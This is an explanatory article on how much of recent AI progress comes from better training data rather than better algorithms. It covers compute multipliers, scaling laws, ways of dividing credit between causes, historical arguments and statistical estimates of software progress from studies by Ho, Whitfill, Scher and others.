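# How Much Recent AI Progress Comes from Better Data

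## What does it mean to credit AI progress to data?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most AI coding tools, learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Training a model to a given level of skill takes far less computation today than it did a few years ago, partly because designs and training methods have improved and partly because the training text is better. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, because the evidence is thin and "better data" is hard to distinguish from "better algorithms".

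### Training and its cost

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a design called its architecture. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and a rule called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

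In post-training, which comes after pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, and it counts letting a model use more computation on each answer as one of them.

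The usual measure in pretraining is loss, the average error in predicting the next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a project for comparing language models at different computing budgets, also uses perplexity, which expresses loss on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other measure is a model's score on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

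Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four for the correction. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

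Loss falls with size in a regular way, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, in work on a model named Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives values for the Chinchilla constants, and with them the small model above ends at a loss of about 2.58. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.13, which reduces perplexity from 13 to 8. For any compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss, but developers often overtrain,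 using a smaller model and more tokens than that split, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### The compute multiplier

Suppose developers train several models with an old recipe and several with a new one, then test them all on the same benchmark.

| Score | Compute with the old recipe | Compute with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10²¹ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 50 | 10²² FLOP | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
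| 60 | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |

On a chart with compute along the bottom (each step a factor of ten) and score up the side, the old and new recipes are two parallel lines. To score 50, the old recipe needs four times as much compute as the new one. That factor of 4 is the compute multiplier, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain. The new recipe also scores six points higher at equal compute, but the meaning of six points depends on how hard the test is, whereas a factor of compute has the same meaning everywhere.

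Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expresses the same idea in dollars. In his example, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), an innovation with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier relative to some fixed earlier method. If the new recipe has a multiplier of 4 over the old one, a run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP. Some writers use the term more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms into one growth rate of about tenfold a year, and most of that growth comes from hardware and spending rather than better recipes.

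Real curves need not be parallel. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found a gap of about 8x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. The gain from such an improvement depends on scale, so its multiplier means little without the amount of compute. It also depends on which old recipe is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a single series of increasingly large modern models that improves by about 63% a year against LSTMs but doesn't improve against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2x.

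### Where data ends and algorithms begin

Software progress is the total reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whatever the cause. *AI software progress*, an overview page from the research institute Epoch AI, includes algorithms, data quality and training techniques, and notes that people often call the total "algorithmic progress". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a model of how low-budget developers catch up with the leaders, combines algorithms and data into one constant that multiplies pretraining compute. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written later for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

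In the narrower sense, algorithmic progress covers improvements to architecture, optimizer and training method, while data progress covers training data that people or programs have selected, cleaned, written or generated better than before. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately for this reason.

"Better" data can mean a larger amount, higher quality, or a closer match to the task. The amount is hard to credit separately because training compute, C ≈ 6ND, already includes the number of tokens, D. Training the same model on twice as much text takes twice the compute, so the improvement is credited to scaling. A larger collection counts as data progress only when the old one would have run out. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that OpenWebText, a public collection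 from 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens. A training run of 200 billion tokens would have to repeat it more than twenty times, so a larger collection would help even if its average page were no better.

Curation improves data quality by extracting clean text from web pages, removing duplicates, filtering out junk and mixing the sources in good proportions. But quality is hard to separate from how well the data matches the tasks a model is judged on. Millidge defines high-quality data as data aligned with the tasks that people care about, and adds that a cynic would say the tests. Results with The Pile, a collection that mixes 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, support his point. In Patel and Han's experiments, training on it worked less well than training on plain web pages. They suspect the reason is the benchmark, which consists mostly of fairly easy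 multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Medical papers are not junk, but they were probably poor preparation for those questions.

The boundary between data and algorithms is also disputed. A workable test is to imagine giving the finished training files to a developer who still uses the old architecture, optimizer and training method. Any gain the developer would get from using those files is data progress.

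UltraFineWeb, a recent public collection, filters documents with a classifier trained to predict which ones will improve a model's performance. Somebody had to invent that method, so it is an algorithm in the everyday sense. But anyone who trains on the filtered files gets the gain, so Patel and Han count it as data. Synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or rewritten, counts as data for the same reason.

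Distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of another, usually larger model, only partly counts as a data improvement. If the larger model writes text, the gain is in the data, and an older training method can use it. If the smaller model instead learns to match the larger one's full list of probabilities for each token, the older method can't use that data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Ho points out that such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. With that included, the two models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the teacher, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the best one yet trained. It mainly contributes to catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to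 match skills that some model already has.

Training environments are the hardest to classify. An environment is a task with a way to check success, such as placing an order on a copy of a shopping website, and developers use it for reinforcement learning. Building thousands of them looks like data work, and Byrnes and others who sort progress into categories generally count paid expert material as data. But environments and a working reinforcement learning method are each useless without the other. Millidge, who thinks most progress overall came from data, considers this kind of training the main true algorithmic advance of recent years, but says it depends vitally on the datasets.

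Studies use different conventions to decide such cases. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) divide performance differences among 809 models into scale, progress shared by the whole field, advantages of particular developers, and a remainder. They list high-quality datasets and teacher models among the developers' advantages. A very good private dataset therefore raises the estimated advantage of its owner, while a very good public dataset that everybody adopts raises the estimate of shared "algorithmic" progress. Because such a study doesn't estimate the contribution of data separately, readers cannot infer from it that data contributed little.

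### Loss or benchmark scores

A multiplier needs a fixed measure of skill. Loss works well for comparing architectures on one body of text, but not for comparing different bodies of text. It is appealing because it is smooth, takes little compute to calculate, and improves visibly even in tiny models.

A model's perplexity on a test text depends both on how good its training data is and on how closely that data resembles the test text. If two models have the same architecture and compute, but one is trained on encyclopedia articles and the other on programming forums, the first will have lower perplexity on new encyclopedia articles and the second on new forum posts. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity "a dataset-relative benchmark" and ran no experiments on datasets, in part for this reason. Better data can even raise perplexity. Removing spam from a training collection may make a model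 worse at predicting a raw sample of the web, which includes spam, but better at the tasks people want it for. A smaller difficulty is that perplexities are directly comparable only between models whose tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut it the same way.

Small experiments support this worry. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) compares models trained on different collections and finds that perplexity does not strongly predict how well they pick up a task from a few examples. The two were still somewhat related, since the model trained on blogs did best on both measures and the one trained on an encyclopedia did worst on both. *Paloma* (2023) ranks six models by their loss on 16 sources of text and by their scores on eight tasks, and no single source gives a ranking that agrees well with all the tasks. The paper cautions against reading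 too much into these correlations, which come from only six models.

So a study based on loss will tend to miss data progress. Relatedly, Byrnes argues that better data probably improves performance on benchmarks and in applications, but not perplexity. Patel and Han, who deliberately vary the training text, instead score their models on ten benchmarks and accept noisier results.

Another problem is that developers know the benchmarks and can buy or generate data that resembles them. Millidge compares the result to a child whose parents have raised it for one exam. Even without having seen the actual questions, that child will beat an equally gifted child who has never been in a classroom, but the exam won't measure the skills the coached child lacks. A data multiplier measured on benchmarks therefore partly reflects this kind of coaching. Ho agrees that benchmarks probably overstate software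 progress, but he expects only a modest correction because models do generalize to some extent. He says he cannot be more precise, and it is hard to see how anyone could be at present.

The numbers also depend on the benchmark. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress over roughly two years was worth 7.5x on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11x on a set of hard mathematics problems.

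### The order in which causes are counted

Even with perfect measurements, the split between data and algorithms can depend on the convention used to divide the credit. Suppose a new architecture alone gives a 4x multiplier and a new dataset alone gives 3x. If their effects were independent, the two together would give 12x. But suppose the measured total is only 8x, perhaps because both help with the same weakness.

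Changing the old recipe's architecture first gives a 4x gain, and changing the dataset then raises the total to 8x, a further gain of 2x. Changing the dataset first gives 3x, which leaves 8/3, or about 2.67x, for the architecture. Because these gains multiply, we convert them to shares of the total by taking their logarithms, which add.

| Way of counting | Architecture | Data | Data's share of the log gain |
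|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 4x | 2x | 33% |
| Data first | 2.67x | 3x | 53% |
| Shapley average | 3.27x | 2.45x | 43% |

So one can report truthfully that data was the smaller cause or that it was the larger one. The last row shows the customary way out, the Shapley average, which comes from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a joint effort. It takes each cause's contribution in every possible order and averages them. For data that means

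½ × [log 3 + (log 8 − log 4)] = log √6,

which corresponds to 2.45x. The same calculation gives the architecture 3.27x, and the two multiply back to 8x. With three causes there are six orders to average, and with four there are twenty-four.

Studies have found this kind of overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x from a set of changes whose separate gains would multiply to 21.7x. Patel and Han found a joint gain of 1.57x a year from models and data, whose separate gains would multiply to about 1.87x. Causes can also depend on each other. If a reinforcement learning method and its training environments each produce no gain alone but a 5x gain together, whichever is counted last gets all the credit, while the Shapley average gives each half the credit on the log scale.

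Averaging makes the shares add up, but it is a convention, and the wrong one for some purposes. The row with the architecture first shows what today's developers would lose by going back to the old dataset. The total would fall from 8x to 4x, so the data is now worth 2x. The meaning of the shares also depends on what is being divided. Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide an improvement between earlier and later models. Mertens and colleagues use them to divide the variation in scores across a whole sample of models. A cause that raised every model's score equally would explain none of that variation, however large the increase.

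## Where does the claim that data drives progress come from?

Researchers argued that data matters more than algorithms long before anyone tried to measure how much each contributed. They made two claims that later writers often conflate. One is that a larger dataset helps more than a cleverer algorithm, and the other is that a better dataset helps more than a larger one. Most of the older evidence concerns only dataset size. For language models, a gain from size alone usually counts as scaling rather than data progress.

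### More data or a better algorithm

By 2001 the web held hundreds of billions of words, but language researchers still tuned and compared their algorithms on collections of a million words or less. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) used far more text for one small task, choosing between words that people mix up, such as "principal" and "principle". Any correctly written sentence contains the right answer, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They trained several standard learning methods on up to a billion words. Accuracy kept rising for all of them, and the extra text mattered more than the choice of method. Banko and Brill suggested that the field might be spending too much on algorithms and too little on collecting text. But they admit that they were lucky to get labels this way, and that most tasks don't allow it.

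In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) made the case for language in general. They compared the Brown Corpus, a classic collection of one million English words, with a trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006. Google's collection came from unfiltered web pages and included spelling mistakes and broken sentences. They conceded that it was in some ways a step backwards, but preferred it because it was a million times larger. They advised using the large-scale data that exists rather than hoping for annotated data that doesn't. They were arguing for more data over better data, whereas people who credit data for progress now usually mean better data.

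The most famous case is ImageNet, a collection of pictures labeled by people. Computer scientists at Princeton published it in 2009 with 3.2 million pictures. Three years later AlexNet, a neural network trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, won an image recognition contest with an error rate of about 16%, against about 26% for the next best entry. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) attributes AlexNet's strength to the dataset. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, credit both the dataset and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that made such large networks practical to train.

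Sun and colleagues also noticed that networks and GPUs had grown for five years while researchers went on training with the same million or so pictures. To test the effect of more data, the team used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images with labels assigned by software, about 20% of them wrong. They trained one network design on random samples of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then fine-tuned each version to find objects in photographs. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. On one standard test, the network scored 34.3 after training on ImageNet alone and 36.7 after training on the full JFT-300M collection. A stronger network trained on ImageNet alone reached 35.5.

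The larger dataset beat the better network in that comparison, but it needed a large network to be of much use. The gain on object detection was 1.87 points with a 50-layer network and 3 points with a 152-layer one. A later survey, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), found the same need for a large network in every paper it covered that used datasets of this kind.

Whether data or algorithms "win" depends partly on how steeply error falls as data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports experiments on translation, language modelling, images and speech in which error followed a power law:

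error = a × D^−β

Here D is the size of the training set. In these experiments a better architecture or optimizer lowered a but left the exponent β unchanged. If so, any algorithmic improvement is equivalent to a specific increase in data. An architecture that cuts error by 10% reduces error as much as multiplying D by 0.9^(−1/β), which is about 1.4 when β is 0.3 and about 2.9 when β is 0.1. When β is small, the curve is shallow, and even a modest algorithmic improvement can save a lot of data. The rule has exceptions, such as the transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

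### Better data or more data

Evidence that a dataset's contents matter, apart from its size, came later. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares JFT-300M with a successor ten times larger, JFT-3B. The model trained on JFT-3B was already ahead before it had trained on 300 million images. Neither model had repeated an image by then, so a shortage of new images can't be the whole explanation. The larger dataset must have been better in some way, perhaps more varied. Its finer labels are a less likely cause. In an earlier test by Sun and colleagues with 30 million images, using 18,000 label categories instead of 1,000 raised the score only from 31.2 to 31.9.

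Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, promoted work on better data in 2021 under the name "data-centric AI". In a talk that year he described a system for spotting defects in sheet steel that was about 76% accurate. Changing the model hadn't improved its accuracy, but improving the data, chiefly by making the labels consistent, raised it to about 93%. The same approach added about 3 points in a second inspection project and less than half a point in a third. These were small industrial datasets, where a few contradictory labels can seriously reduce accuracy, and it isn't obvious how far the results apply to training on trillions of words. Ng also organised a competition that reversed the usual rules by fixing the model and letting entrants change only the data.

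### The argument from history

The boldest historical version of the claim dates from 2016, when the website Edge asked contributors for the most interesting recent scientific news. Alexander Wissner-Gross answered that datasets, rather than algorithms, might be the main limit on progress towards human-level AI. He looked at the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and counted how many years each came after its key algorithm and after its key dataset. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016), a pseudonymous blogger's summary, gives the averages as about 18 years for algorithms and less than 3 for datasets. People who repeat these numbers tend to leave out the "perhaps" and "might" in Wissner-Gross's conclusion.

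He was right to hedge, because he started from successes, so a dataset that sat unused for a decade never entered the average. The lags also depend on what counts as the key algorithm. ImageNet has a publication date, but the algorithm behind AlexNet can be dated in more than one way. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type researchers had developed by the late 1980s, and counting from then gives a lag of more than twenty years. It was also a new design with newer training tricks, and counting from those gives almost no lag.

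Old algorithms and newer datasets seem to be normal even in research that claims no breakthrough, so finding them behind famous results is weak evidence that the datasets caused those results. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that the average dataset in a research paper was about five years old. Algorithms tend to be much older. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) tracks algorithms in language-processing papers and finds that those with steadily growing influence mostly took more than 15 years to reach their peak, though word2vec, a method for representing words as numbers, took only two. The comparison with breakthroughs is loose, because an algorithm's influence may not peak when it first produces one.

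Improvements in hardware also make it harder to tell how much data mattered. One of Wissner-Gross's cases was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, but it also had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million moves a second. The timing of its success may have depended as much on fast enough chips for its search algorithm as on a record of old games.

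ImageNet is evidence both for and against the claim that data drives progress. The contest that AlexNet won in 2012 had already run in 2010 and 2011 on similar data, and the winners, which used hand-designed image features, still had error rates of about 28% and 26%. Making good use of the dataset took a large network, and training that network took GPUs. The training images hardly changed after 2012, yet the winning error rate had fallen below 4% by 2015, so most of that improvement must have come from architecture and compute.

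In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, credits computation. He argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that could exploit ever cheaper computation have beaten methods with human knowledge built in. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Go counts against the view that datasets are the bottleneck, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. Speech and vision are less clear, because there the general methods won by learning from large datasets, which cheap computation made usable. Since data and computation grew together, we can't really tell from a list of breakthroughs which of them was holding the field back.

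### Does the dataset set the limit?

A newer argument is that different models trained on the same data end up behaving alike. James Betker made it in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He had noticed that models with quite different architectures produced the same images, given enough parameters and training time. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He published no measurements to support the observation.

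AI researcher Jack Morris went further in a 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He lists four breakthroughs and matches each with a data source that developers then used at scale for the first time.

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet |
| Transformers (2017) | Text from the web |
| Learning from human feedback (2022) | People's judgements of which text is good |
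| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris thinks the underlying ideas were mostly decades old. He suggests that if nobody had invented transformers, researchers might have used LSTMs or something else to learn from the web. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting an alternative architecture in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

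Even if Betker and Morris are right about where models end up, they leave out how much compute it takes to get there. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested needed many times the compute of transformers to reach the same loss. Someone who cares only about the end result can call the two equivalent, but a compute multiplier measures this difference in compute. Betker partly concedes this when he describes everything other than the dataset as a means of efficiently applying compute to it. Data may well set the limit on what a model can learn while algorithms account for most of the saving in compute.

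### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from data. He says the core architectures and training methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024. He lists some real improvements, including a new optimizer called Muon and better ways to divide a model into specialised parts, but he thinks better data contributed far more than most of them.

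Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He calls their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge believes that matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

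Millidge gives no calculation for this, and the two models did not use equal compute. Llama 2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. By C ≈ 6ND, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²² FLOP and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 about 1.7 × 10²⁴, about twenty times as much. Scale therefore explains part of the gap that seems to come from better data. Millidge would presumably reply that twenty times the compute isn't nearly enough to explain the whole gap. That may well be true, but we can't establish it from this comparison alone.

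Millidge likens the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores rose too fast for genetic change to explain, so the causes must be environmental, such as schooling. In the analogy, the architecture is the inborn aptitude and the dataset is the upbringing. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence and how much reflects practice at the kinds of problems on IQ tests, and the same doubt applies to models. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam, though he doesn't think anyone should care.

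He acknowledges that he can prove little. He is fairly sure from experience in the field but presents no detailed evidence, and his only figure, the revenue of data-labelling companies, measures spending rather than results. He also sees signs that true algorithmic progress is picking up again, and expects its share to grow if the easy gains from data slow down. Another writer, who reposted the essay on a discussion forum, cited Gundlach and colleagues' paper in its support. That writer withdrew the citation after one of the paper's coauthors explained that they had measured loss and had not claimed that data explained the progress that their algorithms did not.

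Millidge proposed an experiment that could settle much of this. Researchers would take an architecture and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, and train each with the same compute, once on 2022 data such as The Pile and once on 2025 data such as Qwen3's. Comparing the four models would show how much the new data improves each recipe, how much the new recipe improves results on each dataset, and how far the two gains overlap. Millidge writes that he would bet heavily on the datasets but could be wrong. Outsiders can't run exactly this test because Alibaba has not released Qwen3's training data, but Patel and Han later ran a version of it with public datasets.

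## What do statistical studies of past models show?

Testing Millidge's claim directly requires training models, so it is cheaper to collect published results for existing models and estimate how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same performance. Nearly all published yearly rates of software progress come from such studies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output left after accounting for growth in inputs. Here the input is training compute, and the remainder is software progress, which includes improvements in both data and algorithms.

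### From fixed targets to a fitted formula

In 2020 two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, re-implemented 15 image recognition models and found that the minimum compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such an estimate depends on the performance target. Algorithms look unimportant if an early model could have reached the target with somewhat more compute, but they seem to explain almost everything if the target is so hard that the early model might have needed an impractical amount.

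In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about every three weeks. They therefore fitted a single formula, based on scaling laws, to all the models. It gave a halving time of about nine months, and most of the gain came from more efficient use of compute rather than of data.

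### The formula for language models

Ho and colleagues adapted this method to language models. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and kept the 231 for which they had a date, a number of parameters, a number of training tokens and a perplexity on one of three standard text collections. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The formula starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumes that parameters and tokens both become more productive at a steady rate:

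N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates n and d are how fast parameters and tokens, respectively, become more effective. The formula omits E, the loss that no model can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it and including it made little difference.

Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d and doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years. The preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The team tried around 90 versions, and pooling the ten that were best at predicting models left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

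Suppose a team trains a model on 10 billion tokens in 2020. Two years later, another team trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens and reaches a loss that the first team would have needed 30 billion tokens to reach. The formula gives the second model an effective dataset of 30 billion tokens, a threefold gain. That gain could come from cleaner text, from an optimizer that gets more out of each token, or from both, for example 2x from the text and 1.5x from the optimizer. The regression can't distinguish these cases because the only facts it includes about the training data are the number of tokens and the year. Better text can also raise n, if it lets a small model match a larger one.

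Ho and colleagues do report separate shares for parameters and data. For the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, which they date to 2021, their Shapley averages are:

| Source of improvement | Share |
|---|---|
| More parameters | 48.6% |
| More training tokens | 32.4% |
| More efficient use of parameters | 2.1% |
| More efficient use of data | 16.8% |

The last row combines the effect of better data with that of every algorithm that learns more from the same text. The split between data and parameters is also unstable. In a footnote to his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The combined rate was much more stable, probably because developers tend to increase N and D together, so a higher n can make up for a lower d and the formula fits about as well.

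Extrapolating the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a saving of about 22,000x, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues advise caution about the extrapolated figure because nothing in their sample shows a saving of even 10,000x, and some improvements may help only at large scale.

### When good methods and large budgets go together

The formula also assumes that all developers are equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out, for example, Anthropic having better methods than xAI. Differences between developers would distort the estimates mainly if they were related to the size of training runs, which they probably are.

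If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, their models are better for both reasons. But the regression includes only the size of the training run, so it attributes the whole advantage to size. That leaves too little improvement to attribute to the passage of time, and the regression underestimates the rate of progress. A developer with excellent methods may instead lead the market with a modest run and see no reason to pay for a huge one. Large runs then come disproportionately from less efficient developers, so the regression underestimates the benefit of size and overestimates the rate of progress.

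Whitfill simulated both cases for dataset size, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumptions.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. They calculate the rate by dividing by an exponent, β, which they estimate at about 0.04. Controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, put β at about 0.37. If β is nine times too small, the resulting rate is nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole rate, compute needs would halve every six years or so instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their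 sample. But Ho has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The objection matters especially for data. Whitfill's example is that large datasets and good methods might go together because both require strong data engineering. If he is right, the regression counts part of the benefit of better data as a benefit of scale, so the estimate of software progress leaves that part out.

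### Estimates from benchmark scores

Later studies replaced perplexity with benchmark scores, although most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one then link the two tests. Their equation for progress is:

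capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe, which explicitly includes data. Models in the same family share a recipe and therefore the same b, so comparing small and large members gives k. This keeps differences between developers from distorting k, the problem Whitfill identified. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

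However, that value of k is based on three families of four models each. Using the Llama 2 value alone gives 4x a year, and using the Llama 3.1 value gives 20x. The team couldn't explain the difference, and its overall range is 1x to 50x. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 3.5x or 2.7x, depending on how one defines the leading models. These last two figures are probably too low. Newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so fitting a line to all of them counts some of the improvement from recipes as an effect of compute.

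The main estimate leaves out distilled models, whose compute totals don't include the teacher's. Including them lowers the estimate only from 6x to 5x. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled or how much synthetic text they used. Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

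Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In their account:

growth in time horizon = slope × (growth in compute + growth in software efficiency)

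Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency grows about 3.5x a year. They calculated this from the known trends in time horizon and compute and the slope relating the two, with the growth rates of time horizon, compute and software efficiency all expressed logarithmically. To find the slope, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods and data hardly change from one size to the next. They inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, so the estimate is a less independent check than it seems.

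### Catching up and moving ahead

All these studies try to estimate how quickly better software would improve the best models. That is hard to observe because it depends on training runs that nobody carried out. For example, finding out how much compute 2012 methods would need to match a 2023 model would have required extremely expensive training runs using those older methods. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because, once a model reaches some level of performance, researchers can see how little compute later models need to reach it.

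Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. He took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate of decline was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57x a year.

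The individual results range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The 30,000x result is for a performance level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored at the same level with much less estimated compute. Developers did not discover how to cut the compute needed tenfold in a week, so Grok 3 was presumably inefficient. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which works out to 5¹², or 244 million, times a year.

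A commenter argued that the headline number depended heavily on Grok 3 and another very large model. Scher recalculated without them and got 44x, with the median still at 16x, and the commenter withdrew that point. The commenter still thought the rates were too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so they use more compute per answer in place of training compute. Scher expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

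Catching up to the best models can be faster than improving on them, because followers know that a capability is possible and may know how someone achieved it. They can also train on the leading model's output, which is called distillation, so Scher keeps distilled models in his sample. Including them helps estimate how soon a capability will spread, but it makes his rate a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

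### How the estimates compare

The intervals below are not all of the same kind. Some are statistical, while others are one person's judgement.

| Estimate | Measure of skill | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Time horizon | About 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
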